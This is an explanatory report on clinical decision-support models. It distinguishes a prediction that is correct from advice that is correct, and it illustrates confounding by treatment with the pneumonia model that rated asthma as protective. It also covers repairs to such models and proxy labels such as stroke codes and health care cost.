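# When clinicians reject a correct AI recommendation

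## What it means for a rejected recommendation to be correct

Hospitals use software to estimate how ill a patient is likely to become and to suggest what to do about it. Some programs follow rules that experts wrote, and others use a model trained on the records of earlier patients. A clinician usually has the final say and can reject the suggestion. Whether rejecting it is a mistake depends on whether the suggestion was correct, and in medicine a suggestion can be correct in one sense and wrong in another.

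In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman with a transplanted kidney comes to an emergency department with a fever and a chest infection. The hospital's model estimates her risk of dying within 30 days at 2%. The hospital's rule is to send patients below 4% home with tablets, but the physician on duty admits her.

The model is accurate. About 2 in 100 earlier patients with records like hers died. But the hospital had admitted nearly all of them and started intravenous antibiotics within hours, because doctors know that transplant drugs weaken the body's defence against infection. If 8 in 100 would have died at home, sending this woman home is a bad idea even though the 2% figure is correct for the earlier patients.

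An output is correct as prediction if it matches what happened to similar patients under the care they actually received. It is correct as advice if acting on it would give the patient a better expected outcome than the alternatives. A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Say the hospital admitted 98% of such patients, the risk of death is 1.9% in hospital and 8% at home, and the few who went home were otherwise no different from the rest. The risk in the records is then

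0.98 × 1.9% + 0.02 × 8% ≈ 2.0%.

The model learns the 2.0%. The physician needs to compare the 1.9% with the 8%, and neither number appears in the output.

The word "expected" matters because the woman would probably have lived if she had gone home, as 92 in 100 would, and her survival would not have made the advice good. A model can also give the right advice from an inaccurate prediction. If it had put a patient's risk at 30% when the true figure was 15%, the hospital would have admitted that patient at either figure.

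### From measurements to an action

A recommendation such as "send her home" depends on a probability and a threshold. The model calculates the probability from features, which are recorded facts about the patient such as age, heart rate and past illnesses. Someone has chosen the threshold, and the hospital has assigned one action to probabilities above it and another to those below.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for choosing advanced over conservative surgery. That threshold reflects a judgement about how harm compares with benefit. Let B be the benefit of advanced surgery to a woman whose tumour is malignant, and H its harm to a woman whose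 tumour is benign. At probability p the expected benefit is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)H, and these balance where p/(1 − p) = H/B. A threshold of 10% makes H/B equal to 1/9, so whoever sets it accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour that gets advanced surgery. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. A woman with an estimated probability of 20% could therefore get opposite recommendations from two hospitals that use the same model with different thresholds.

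The assumption about treatment so far, that B and H are about the same for every woman with the same probability, is fairly easy to see. It is harder to see what a model assumes about treatment when it predicts a future outcome. An ovarian tumour is malignant or benign before the surgeon decides anything, but whether a patient with an infection dies depends partly on what the doctors do next, so the predicted probability already assumes some treatment. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) describes such a model as giving the chance of an outcome on the assumption that "we will keep making the same treatment decisions as we always did", even though the hospital then uses the output to make different decisions.

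van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call the resulting number a risk "under current care". They warn against reading a low one as permission to treat less, since the risk may be low exactly because such patients received adequate treatment. A high one is not much better as a guide, because the model holds no estimate of how the patient would do under some more aggressive treatment. The low scores are probably the more treacherous in practice. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, lists "AI omission trust" among the ways clinicians use these systems: they tend to take a low-risk score, or the absence of an alert, as active reassurance.

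### What the usual scores and terms mean

Two basic scores for a model of this kind are its AUC (area under the curve) and its calibration. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. ADNEX reached 0.91 in a test on 894 women, so it gave the woman with the malignant tumour the higher estimate in about 91 of 100 such pairs. The AUC depends only on the ranking. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery, however likely she was to have cancer.

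Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% should have the event. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, note that researchers assess it far less often than they assess how well a model ranks patients. They describe a test of two British models of 10-year heart risk on 2 million patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the slightly higher AUC overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

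AUC and calibration both compare the model's output with a label, the recorded quantity it was trained to predict. Sometimes the label is the outcome of interest itself, such as death, but often it is a proxy. A developer who wants to predict heart disease may train on diagnosis codes, but a patient with heart disease who never saw a doctor has no code. Good scores would then show only that the model predicts the codes well.

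Even with a perfect label, the records can mislead if the care a group received changed its outcomes, making the group look safer or sicker than it would be without that care. This is called confounding by treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to start a patient on statins. Its developers ignored the statins that people began taking during follow-up, so a person can appear to be at low risk because similar people later went on the drug.

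A related problem is confounding by indication, in which the reason for prescribing a treatment distorts the treatment's apparent effect. van Geloven and colleagues considered a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, using a New Zealand model of heart risk built on data from more than 400,000 people. The model predicted a five-year risk of 11% for her, but 8% for a woman who was identical except that she did not take the medication. The likely explanation is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model did not include, had led doctors to prescribe the medication and had also raised patients' risk. Both percentages may be good predictions for the groups they describe, but the difference between them is no guide to whether she should stop taking the medication.

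### Risk models and treatment policies

The systems discussed so far are risk models, which estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death, from a patient's features. A treatment policy is a rule that maps a patient's recorded state to a recommended treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses f(x) for the model's estimate for a patient with features x, and λ for the threshold. When a hospital attaches an action to the score, as in the rule "treat if f(x) > λ, otherwise do not", it creates a treatment policy, even if nobody designed it as one.

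The 2022 paper *From algorithms to action* describes a hypothetical model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour grew before treatment. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. A clinician who wants to spare dying patients a pointless treatment therefore withholds palliative radiotherapy from those with the shortest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so a policy based on accurate predictions takes the treatment away from the patients it would have helped most.

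Developers can also skip the separate risk estimate and learn a policy directly from records of states, treatments and outcomes. It is then less clear what "correct as prediction" means, because the policy outputs an action and patients' records don't show which action was right. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) makes roughly this point in a footnote: accuracy is a more suitable measure for diagnoses than for treatment recommendations. Such a policy still contains a prediction that patients in a given state who received the recommended treatment did better than those who received another. That can be true of the records even if the treatment did not cause the difference.

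Systems built on large language models often give a diagnosis and a plan together, and the diagnosis can be right when the plan is unsafe. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 96 cardiology admissions to seven AI systems, releasing the evidence day by day, and rated every test, treatment and discharge plan. Of the runs that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm, most often because the system omitted something urgent or reached a conclusion too early. The figure was 76.2% on American hospital records and 39.6% on published case descriptions, but the researchers ran only systems they could host themselves on those two sets, so the three numbers are not directly comparable. The ratings cover foreseeable harm, not injuries to real patients. A language model scored the decisions,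 and physicians re-rated a sample to correct its rates. The model and the physicians disagreed most about potential harm, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the finding that a right diagnosis often came with an unsafe plan seems hard to dismiss.

### Accepting and rejecting

An override is a clinician's decision to act differently from what the system recommends. For example, a doctor may see a dose warning and prescribe the drug anyway because the patient has already tolerated it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, lists this reason among the acceptable ones. An override is therefore not necessarily an error, and a high override rate may reflect the software more than the doctors. The reviewers in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* judged only 28 of 382 drug alerts clinically relevant. They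 had chosen alerts that doctors often overrode, so the share for all alerts may well be higher.

Whether an override is an error depends on whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses categories from earlier research that also name the cases without an error. The table gives its terms in brackets.

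| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as advice | No error (correct adherence) | Under-reliance (detrimental override) |
| Incorrect as advice | Over-reliance (detrimental adherence) | No error (corrective override) |

The row labels need the words "as advice" because sorting the cases by correctness as prediction would misplace the physician in the opening example. She would be in the top right cell, as a doctor who ignored an accurate model, when she belongs in the bottom right. Mishra and colleagues did not have this problem because their 240 participants judged the prices of used cars, which do not depend on any treatment that follows the prediction. Much of the vocabulary for reliance on AI fits tasks like this, where a correct answer exists and the only task is to predict it.

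*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) uses a slightly different standard, comparing the advice with the answer the person would have reached alone. A doctor who rejects an accurate diagnosis from the system is under-reliant, and the patient may die as a result. This standard adds a middle case, in which the advice is about as good as the doctor's own judgement and it matters little whether she takes it.

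### Two grounds for refusing

A clinician who rejects a correct prediction may object that it implies something false about the disease. If a model's risk estimate falls when "kidney transplant" is added to the record, the model, read as a medical claim, implies that a transplant protects people from infections. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective. The clinician may also object that the output implies a dangerous treatment, whatever it implies about the disease, as with the sepsis policies that withheld treatment from the sickest patients.

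A doctor who objects that a model describes the disease wrongly needs different evidence from one who objects that the treatment is dangerous. She can check the description against known physiology before the model is used on patients, but to show that the treatment is dangerous she needs some idea of how patients fare with and without it. The two faults don't always occur together. In the radiotherapy example, the model is right that fast-growing tumours kill sooner, and only the treatment is wrong. A model that describes the disease wrongly may do no harm in a hospital that admits every transplant patient regardless of the score.

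The physician in the opening example can fairly object that the transplant did not cause the low risk. She would be mistaken to say that the 2% is false, because 2% is what happened.

Some refusals have no clear place in the table because nobody can tell whether the objection is good. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor fears a bleed and prefers to watch and wait. Clinical guidelines do not settle which is better, and the patient, who has had bad experiences with these drugs, may weigh the risks differently than the system or the doctor does.

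Explaining why a recommendation was rejected seems to affect how AI systems respond. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues stopped AI systems at their first error, gave them one of two kinds of feedback, and let them continue. A simple instruction to reconsider resolved 24.8% of the errors, while a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the clinical reason resolved 73.6%. However, a new potentially unsafe decision followed 30.2% of the corrections, compared with 19.7% of the simple instructions to reconsider.

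## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University trained several kinds of model to estimate the risk of death for patients with pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the models associated a history of asthma with a lower risk. This matched the patient records, but doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, and a hospital that acted on the model's rule could have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

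### The aim and the data

Much of the motive for the project was financial. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, cite estimates that a hospital case cost $7,517 in 1994 and an outpatient case $421 at most. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, describe the intended tool as a model that physicians could consult when unsure about sending a patient home, ideally one simple enough to work out on paper.

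The project's main dataset covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. For each patient, the dataset recorded about 46 findings that an emergency physician would normally have, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma.

All of these patients had been in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out that a model built on such data predicts the risk of dying as an inpatient. To use it to decide whom to send home, they had to assume that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often as outpatients. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) states the same assumption and explains why the researchers could not avoid it. The ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to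 hospital or home, but such a trial would be unethical because it would send home some severely ill people who would have done better in hospital. The project's researchers had therefore described the general problem in print from the start, whether or not anyone had yet connected it with asthma.

Ambrosino and colleagues did guard against a different error, which was labelling a patient low risk who then died. Their clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled low risk to die, so the researchers penalised the rule-learning program more heavily for this error than for the opposite one. With a penalty 30 times as large, the rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, and 15 of those died. Even a very large penalty of this kind does not correct the asthma error, because it applies only when the records show that a patient labelled low risk died, and an asthmatic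 patient whom the hospital saved counts as a correct low-risk label.

### The rule and the decision

The account of what happened next comes from Caruana and colleagues, writing in 2015. Rich Caruana had helped train the project's models as a graduate student. One of the methods produced if-then rules that people could read, and on one of the datasets it produced this one:

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

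Caruana and colleagues explain that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than pneumonia patients in general because they usually went straight to the intensive care unit, where the treatment was very effective.

The most accurate models in the project were neural nets, which pass a patient's findings through layers of weighted sums. On one dataset the neural net reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each finding a single weight and adds up the results. The team had hoped to test a model in a clinical trial, but they decided the neural net was too risky to use on patients and went ahead with logistic regression.

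The neural net's developers and their medical colleagues rejected it before any patient's care depended on it. No one had seen the asthma pattern inside the neural net, but the team inferred that it must have learned the pattern because the rule-learning program had. That inference seems safe, since logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight.

The team made the decision mainly because they worried about patterns like the asthma one that nobody had noticed. They knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern itself. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, and the neural net might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. With logistic regression, someone could read the list of weights, find the one for asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive.

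### What the original papers document

The 1995 and 1997 papers both list asthma among the inputs, but neither prints an asthma rule. Their example rules are unsurprising, such as low risk for a patient under 23 with adequate blood oxygen. The asthma rule, its explanation and the reasons for dropping the neural net all come from what Caruana and his co-authors wrote later. Caruana worked on the original project, and some of his co-authors' acknowledgements go to doctors from it, so there is little reason to doubt the outline. Cooper and colleagues also raise the underlying worry in the 1997 paper, where they call the "black-box nature" of neural nets a weakness because it is hard to inspect what a trained net has learned or to add medical knowledge that the data lack.

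The source of the two AUCs is less clear. They match results that Cooper and colleagues published in 2005, where a neural net scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. If they come from that paper, they apply to a different dataset, of 2,287 patients treated in hospital or at home, and to a different outcome. Those models predicted a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. More than half of the dire outcomes in the test set did not involve a death.

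The comparison also overstates the neural net's advantage. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients but 0.774 when trained on 1,601. The 2005 paper tentatively attributes the drop to how the researchers selected the regression's variables. A set of 35 readable rules scored 0.851 on the same patients. Those rules used 22 variables, and asthma does not appear to be one of them.

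So the asthma rule probably came from the larger inpatient dataset, where the neural net had much less of an advantage, about 0.02 in AUC according to Caruana and colleagues. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of all eight of their models were within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that it would usually take tens or hundreds of thousands of patients to show that any of the models really differed from logistic regression. The team therefore gave up very little accuracy on this dataset for the sake of safety.

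The explanation is also somewhat uncertain. The 2015 paper presents the intensive care as fact, but Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the doctors were more tentative. They thought most asthmatic patients were "probably" admitted at once, "or possibly even" sent to intensive care. They added that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and so seek care sooner.

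The right advice depends on why the asthmatic patients survived. If intensive care kept them alive, sending them home would be dangerous. If they survived because they arrived early, before their pneumonia became severe, some of them might have done well at home on tablets. The inpatient data would also fit a third explanation. Doctors may have admitted patients with mild pneumonia whom they would have sent home if not for their asthma, so the asthmatics in the hospital records were less ill to begin with. Caruana and colleagues write that asthmatics have "much higher risk (if not hospitalized)". That is well-founded medical opinion, but a dataset without outpatients cannot confirm it.

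### Risk under usual care and risk at home

Let x be a patient's recorded features. The risk of death under current care is P(death | x), but the risk that matters when deciding whether to send the patient home is P(death | x, do(home)). Here do(home) means that the hospital sends home everyone with features x, not just the patients doctors would have picked.

If a proportion q of these patients receive intensive care, the rest go home, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the recorded risk is the same kind of weighted average as in the kidney-transplant example:

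P(death | x) = q × P(death | x, do(intensive care)) + (1 − q) × P(death | x, do(home)).

An invented cohort shows what this does to the numbers. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia die at a rate of 5% with intensive care and 25% at home, and 95% of them get intensive care. Their recorded death rate is then

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%,

compared with 11% for other patients. A hospital now adopts a model that has learned these rates correctly and sends home everyone whose estimated risk is below 8%. Of 1,000 asthmatic patients, 60 would have died under the old arrangements. The hospital sends all 1,000 home, and 250 die.

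The risk at home barely affects the recorded rate because so few asthmatic patients went home. If half of those patients died instead of a quarter, the recorded rate would rise only to 7.25%, and the model would still send everyone home. The better a hospital recognises and treats a dangerous condition, the safer that condition looks in its records. The project's main dataset included nobody treated at home, so the last term of the equation was missing.

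In their 2005 paper, Cooper and colleagues relied on this assumption when they estimated that American hospitals could save about $1.5 billion a year. Their neural net recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, and only five of those 394 had had a dire outcome. But doctors had treated 132 of the 394 in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that nobody knows how those patients would have fared at home. They argue that the assumption is more tenable because they considered only patients with a risk near 1%. That helps with patients who are not very ill, but not with those whose risk is low because of the treatment.

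They do cite better evidence for the general idea. In a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, giving clinicians a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. The clinicians in that trial received a prediction to consider, which is much safer than the automatic rule in the invented cohort.

### A model that people can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 inpatients in 2015 with a newer kind of model, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. They wanted to know whether a model could be as accurate as the best black boxes and still be open to inspection. For the risk of death p, its formula is

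log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The left-hand side is the log odds of death, which the paper calls the risk score. A score of 0 means a risk of 50%, and a score of about −2.2 means 10%, close to the average in this dataset. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points to add or subtract for one feature, such as age. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Each fᵢⱼ gives the points to add or subtract for a pair of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Cancer and age are such a pair, because cancer raised the score most in the youngest patients.

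The training procedure fits the single-feature curves first, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining error. The final model kept 10 pairs along with the 46 single features, for a total of 56 terms. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees and are much harder to interpret.

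Because the model adds its terms together, an expert can plot each one and judge it separately. The plot for age is flat until about 50 and climbs steeply from the late sixties. The plot for heart rate has an odd gap between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues found that the database recorded every heart rate in that range as zero, as it did when nobody had measured the heart rate. The plot for asthma has two values, and the value for patients with asthma is below zero.

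In the invented cohort, a patient without asthma has a risk of 11%, which is a score of −2.09. Asthma subtracts 0.66, giving a score of −2.75, or a risk of 6%. If an expert redraws the plot of the asthma term so that asthma makes no difference, the asthmatic patient's score rises to −2.09 and her estimated risk to 11%, which is above the threshold for admission. The expert can also make asthma raise the estimated risk. The term would have to add 0.99 to reach the true home risk of 25%.

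The model contained other suspicious-looking terms. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and the project team had not noticed either in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients get care earlier and more aggressively, and proposed removing or editing the terms if further investigation confirmed it. In a later talk, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana added heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list. He told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen such patterns. This is his impression from looking at many models rather than a count.

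The chest pain term shows how much an editor has to know. The 2015 paper's "history of chest pain" seems to be the variable that the 1997 paper, using the same data, lists as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing in that is often a symptom of the pneumonia itself. A patient with that symptom doesn't necessarily have a long medical history and a doctor who watches her closely. The low risk may still come from earlier treatment, but it may also reflect the kind of pneumonia that causes the pain. In that case, an editor who deleted the term would remove accurate, useful information.

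### Four ways to repair the model

A hospital that has found the asthma pattern can drop the asthma feature and retrain, edit the asthma term, retrain without asthmatic patients, or build a model that predicts risk under a specified treatment. To compare these options, suppose the invented cohort has 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them with asthma. Wheezing affects 900 of the asthmatic patients and 450 of the other 9,000, but doesn't change anyone's risk.

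| Repair | Estimated risk for an asthmatic patient | Result at the 8% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | All 1,000 go home |
| Drop the asthma feature and retrain | 7.7% with wheezing, 10.9% without | 900 go home |
| Edit the asthma term to zero | 11% | All admitted |
| Retrain without asthmatic patients | 11% | All admitted |
| Predict the risk if sent home | 25% | All admitted |

Removing the asthma feature, the most obvious repair, works worst. The model then learns that wheezing patients die less often, because two-thirds of them have asthma. It sends home 900 asthmatic patients, and about 230 of the original 1,000 die instead of 250. It also sends home the 450 other patients who wheeze, whom the unrepaired model would have admitted. The real dataset included both wheezing and chronic lung disease, so this could easily have happened. Caruana says that removing the variables does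 not solve the problem. In the later talk, he advises keeping a troublesome feature during training, so that it absorbs as much of the pattern as possible, and deleting or changing its term afterwards.

Editing the asthma term works in the table because that term holds the whole pattern and the wheezing term is flat. With real records, one term rarely holds the whole pattern. If doctors had noted asthma in only half of the patients who had it, the wheezing term would hold some of the pattern for the other half, and editing the asthma term would leave it there. Part of the effect can also end up in a pairwise term, such as one for asthma and age. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves describe correlations, and that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the curves of correlated features. An editor who finds one bad term therefore has to check related terms for the same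 pattern.

The editor also has to decide what value to give the term. The 11% in the table is high enough to get the patient admitted, but less than half of her risk at home. With a threshold of 12%, the edited model would send all 1,000 asthmatic patients home, just as the original did. To add 0.99 points, the editor would already have to know that the home risk was 25%, which she cannot learn from the model.

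Retraining without the asthmatic patients has the same limitation. The resulting model has no information about asthma, so it assigns an asthmatic patient the same risk as anyone else with the same other findings. Retraining does remove the pattern from the wheezing term, as long as the records identify everyone with asthma. But a hospital that did the same for chest pain, heart disease and chronic lung disease would lose a large part of its data, including many of the patients it most needs to learn about. Caruana and colleagues mention another option for the neural nets, relabeling every asthmatic patient as having died. Asthmatic patients would then be admitted, but the researchers note that the relabeling confuses receiving care with dying.

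A model that predicts risk under each treatment estimates the two quantities the physician needs to compare, P(death | x, do(hospital)) and P(death | x, do(home)). One way to build such a model is to include the treatment as an input, fit the model to patients who received each treatment, and then predict with the treatment set to each value in turn. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues planned something close to this, with predictions "conditioned on whether a patient is treated as an inpatient or an outpatient". They had the data for it by 2005, but the neural net they published that year gave a single risk for each patient. It used the place of care only during training, as an extra quantity to predict, meant to help it learn.

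This approach needs patients of each kind to have received each treatment. Caruana gave the *North Carolina Medical Journal* the example of a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. If the staff always follow the policy, nobody can learn these patients' risk without aspirin from that hospital's data, however much there is. A model will usually still estimate the risk, but only by extrapolating from other kinds of patient. Even when some patients were treated at home, there may be too few to learn from. In the 2005 study, only five of the 280 test patients whom doctors actually treated at home had a dire outcome, so a separate estimate for asthmatics would have been based on almost no data.

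It also needs the records to contain whatever led doctors to choose one treatment over the other. Suppose the 50 asthmatic patients who went home in the cohort had been the mildest cases, chosen by physicians who saw that they were breathing comfortably but didn't write it down, and that two of them had died. The model would then estimate the risk at home at 4% for asthmatic patients in general and recommend sending them all home. This would repeat the original mistake, even though the model was designed to account for treatment.

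For a hospital with only inpatient records, editing the term is probably the best of the four repairs, as long as everyone understands that the new value is a clinical judgement and not an estimate. A hospital with good records of both inpatient and outpatient care should try to predict the risk under each, and have clinicians check the results for the groups they would be most reluctant to send home. None of these repairs is likely to improve the model's AUC on past patients, and some will lower it, because they remove a real pattern in the data.

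### When the unedited model is the right one

Caruana writes that models and data "are not in and of themselves inherently right or wrong", and that it depends on their intended use. An insurer setting prices and reserves needs to know how many patients will die, and asthmatic patients do die less often under the care they receive, so editing the model's asthma term would make the insurer's forecasts worse. In this report's terms, the unedited model is correct as prediction but incorrect as advice about whom to admit.

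Even the insurer can rely on the model only while hospitals go on treating asthma as an emergency. If the hospital in the invented cohort started using the model to decide admissions, an insurer that had budgeted for 60 deaths among 1,000 asthmatic patients would see 250 deaths. A model retrained on the new records would rate asthma as very dangerous, so the hospital would start admitting asthmatic patients again, and after a few years of good results asthma would look protective again.

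## Labels that record something other than the disease

The pneumonia models predicted death, which hospitals record fairly reliably. Strokes, heart attacks and a need for extra care are harder to record, so developers usually train models on a proxy, such as a diagnosis code or the size of a bill. A bad proxy mislabels which patients were ill, so it is misleading even when treatment doesn't change the outcome, unlike the confounding by treatment in the asthma case.

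### From an illness to a code

Several people have to act before a stroke becomes a positive label in a training set. The patient has to notice the symptoms and go to a hospital. A doctor has to suspect a stroke, order a scan and read it correctly. Then someone has to enter a code, often in order to send a bill. Leaving false alarms aside, the chance that a patient with features x ends up with a stroke code is

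P(code | x) = P(stroke | x) × P(seeks care | stroke, x) × P(diagnosis | stroke, care, x) × P(code | diagnosis, x).

Only the first factor describes the disease. Take two invented groups with the same 2% risk of stroke. People in the first group see doctors often: 95% of those who have a stroke go to hospital, doctors diagnose 90% of these, and clerks code 95% of the diagnoses. In the second group the figures are 60%, 70% and 95%. The recorded stroke rates are then

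2% × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 1.6% for the first group, and

2% × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 0.8% for the second.

A model trained on the codes learns to predict twice the risk for the first group. If the developer then tests it on more records from the same hospitals, this mistake raises its AUC, because the test codes follow the same pattern.

Real records are distorted in similar ways. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, collect examples from earlier research. Cancer patients who live far from a treatment centre get less screening. The date on a diabetes code is when a doctor diagnosed the disease, not when it began. Financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new diagnoses, though presumably not the number of people with depression.

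Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, estimate that doctors in Florida miss strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in other patients, mostly because they test Black patients less. The researchers could study these cases because a stroke that the first doctor missed can be identified afterwards. A model trained only on the first doctor's diagnoses would underestimate Black patients' risk of stroke.

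Developers can also distort a training set by keeping only patients with plenty of data. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Anaesthetists rate patients' health before surgery, with class 1 for the healthiest and higher classes for sicker patients. Patients in class 4 had laboratory results on about five times as many days as patients in class 1, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. A training set limited to well-documented patients will therefore consist largely of sick ones.

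### Stroke codes and people who see doctors often

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, give an example of what a model learns from such codes. They used logistic regression to predict stroke diagnoses in emergency department patients from their diagnoses in the previous year. The strongest predictors included an earlier stroke, which made medical sense, but also accidental injury, sinus infection and colon cancer screening, which did not. Accidental injury had a coefficient of 0.285, which corresponds to odds of a stroke diagnosis about a third higher.

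A sprained wrist is probably on this list mostly because it identifies people who go to hospital, not because it causes strokes. Someone who goes in with a sprained wrist will probably also go in with a numb hand, and a doctor may then find a small stroke. A person who stays at home with the same numbness never gets the code. Some of the connection between injuries and strokes may still be real, since a small stroke can make a person fall, and a neck injury can tear an artery that supplies the brain.

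Mullainathan and Obermeyer also fitted the model to a different label, death within 30 days, which is recorded whether or not the patient tends to seek care. The coefficient for accidental injury fell to 0.007, close to zero. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. People die within 30 days for many reasons, and most stroke patients live longer than that, so a real link between injuries and strokes might barely show up in deaths. For the same reason, death is a poor replacement for the stroke label, though it is useful for checking it.

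The faulty label would do the most harm if a hospital used the model to decide whom to scan. The hospital would scan more of the people who already see doctors often, find more of their strokes, and add those cases to the next training set. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that models trained on imperfectly measured health data can magnify existing errors as well as reproduce them.

A better label depends less on anyone's judgement. For heart attacks, in his slides in MPOG's *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Obermeyer proposes training on blockages that doctors see when they examine the coronary arteries with a catheter, which he calls a good but imperfect proxy for the truth. But doctors test only 1 or 2% of the patients, and the rest have no such label. One way around this is to compare shifts, since doctors test more patients on some shifts than on others for reasons unrelated to the patients.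 Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) used such comparisons in *Diagnosing Physician Error* and concluded that doctors test too many low-risk patients for heart attack and too few high-risk ones. A model trained to imitate their testing decisions would learn both mistakes.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known bad proxy is probably health care cost. Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, whose label was the patient's future health care costs. The study used the scores and records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For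 those above the 55th, the hospital asked the patient's own doctor to consider whether the programme would help.

Slides on the study in SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias* describe the software as accurate at its stated task of predicting costs. But at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

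On average across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active conditions than White patients (1.90 compared with 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 compared with $7,540). They also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. American health care spends less on a Black patient than on an equally ill White patient, so a model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce the difference.

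Suppose a doctor has a Black patient with five chronic conditions whose score is just below the automatic cut-off. She objects, correctly, that the score understates how much help he needs. Evidence that the software predicts costs well wouldn't refute her objection, because she isn't disputing his costs. Her objection would be wrong if the hospital were using the score to plan next year's budget.

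The developers' choice was understandable, since sicker people tend to cost more. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* quotes the researchers as calling this kind of bias "particularly pernicious because it can arise from reasonable choices".

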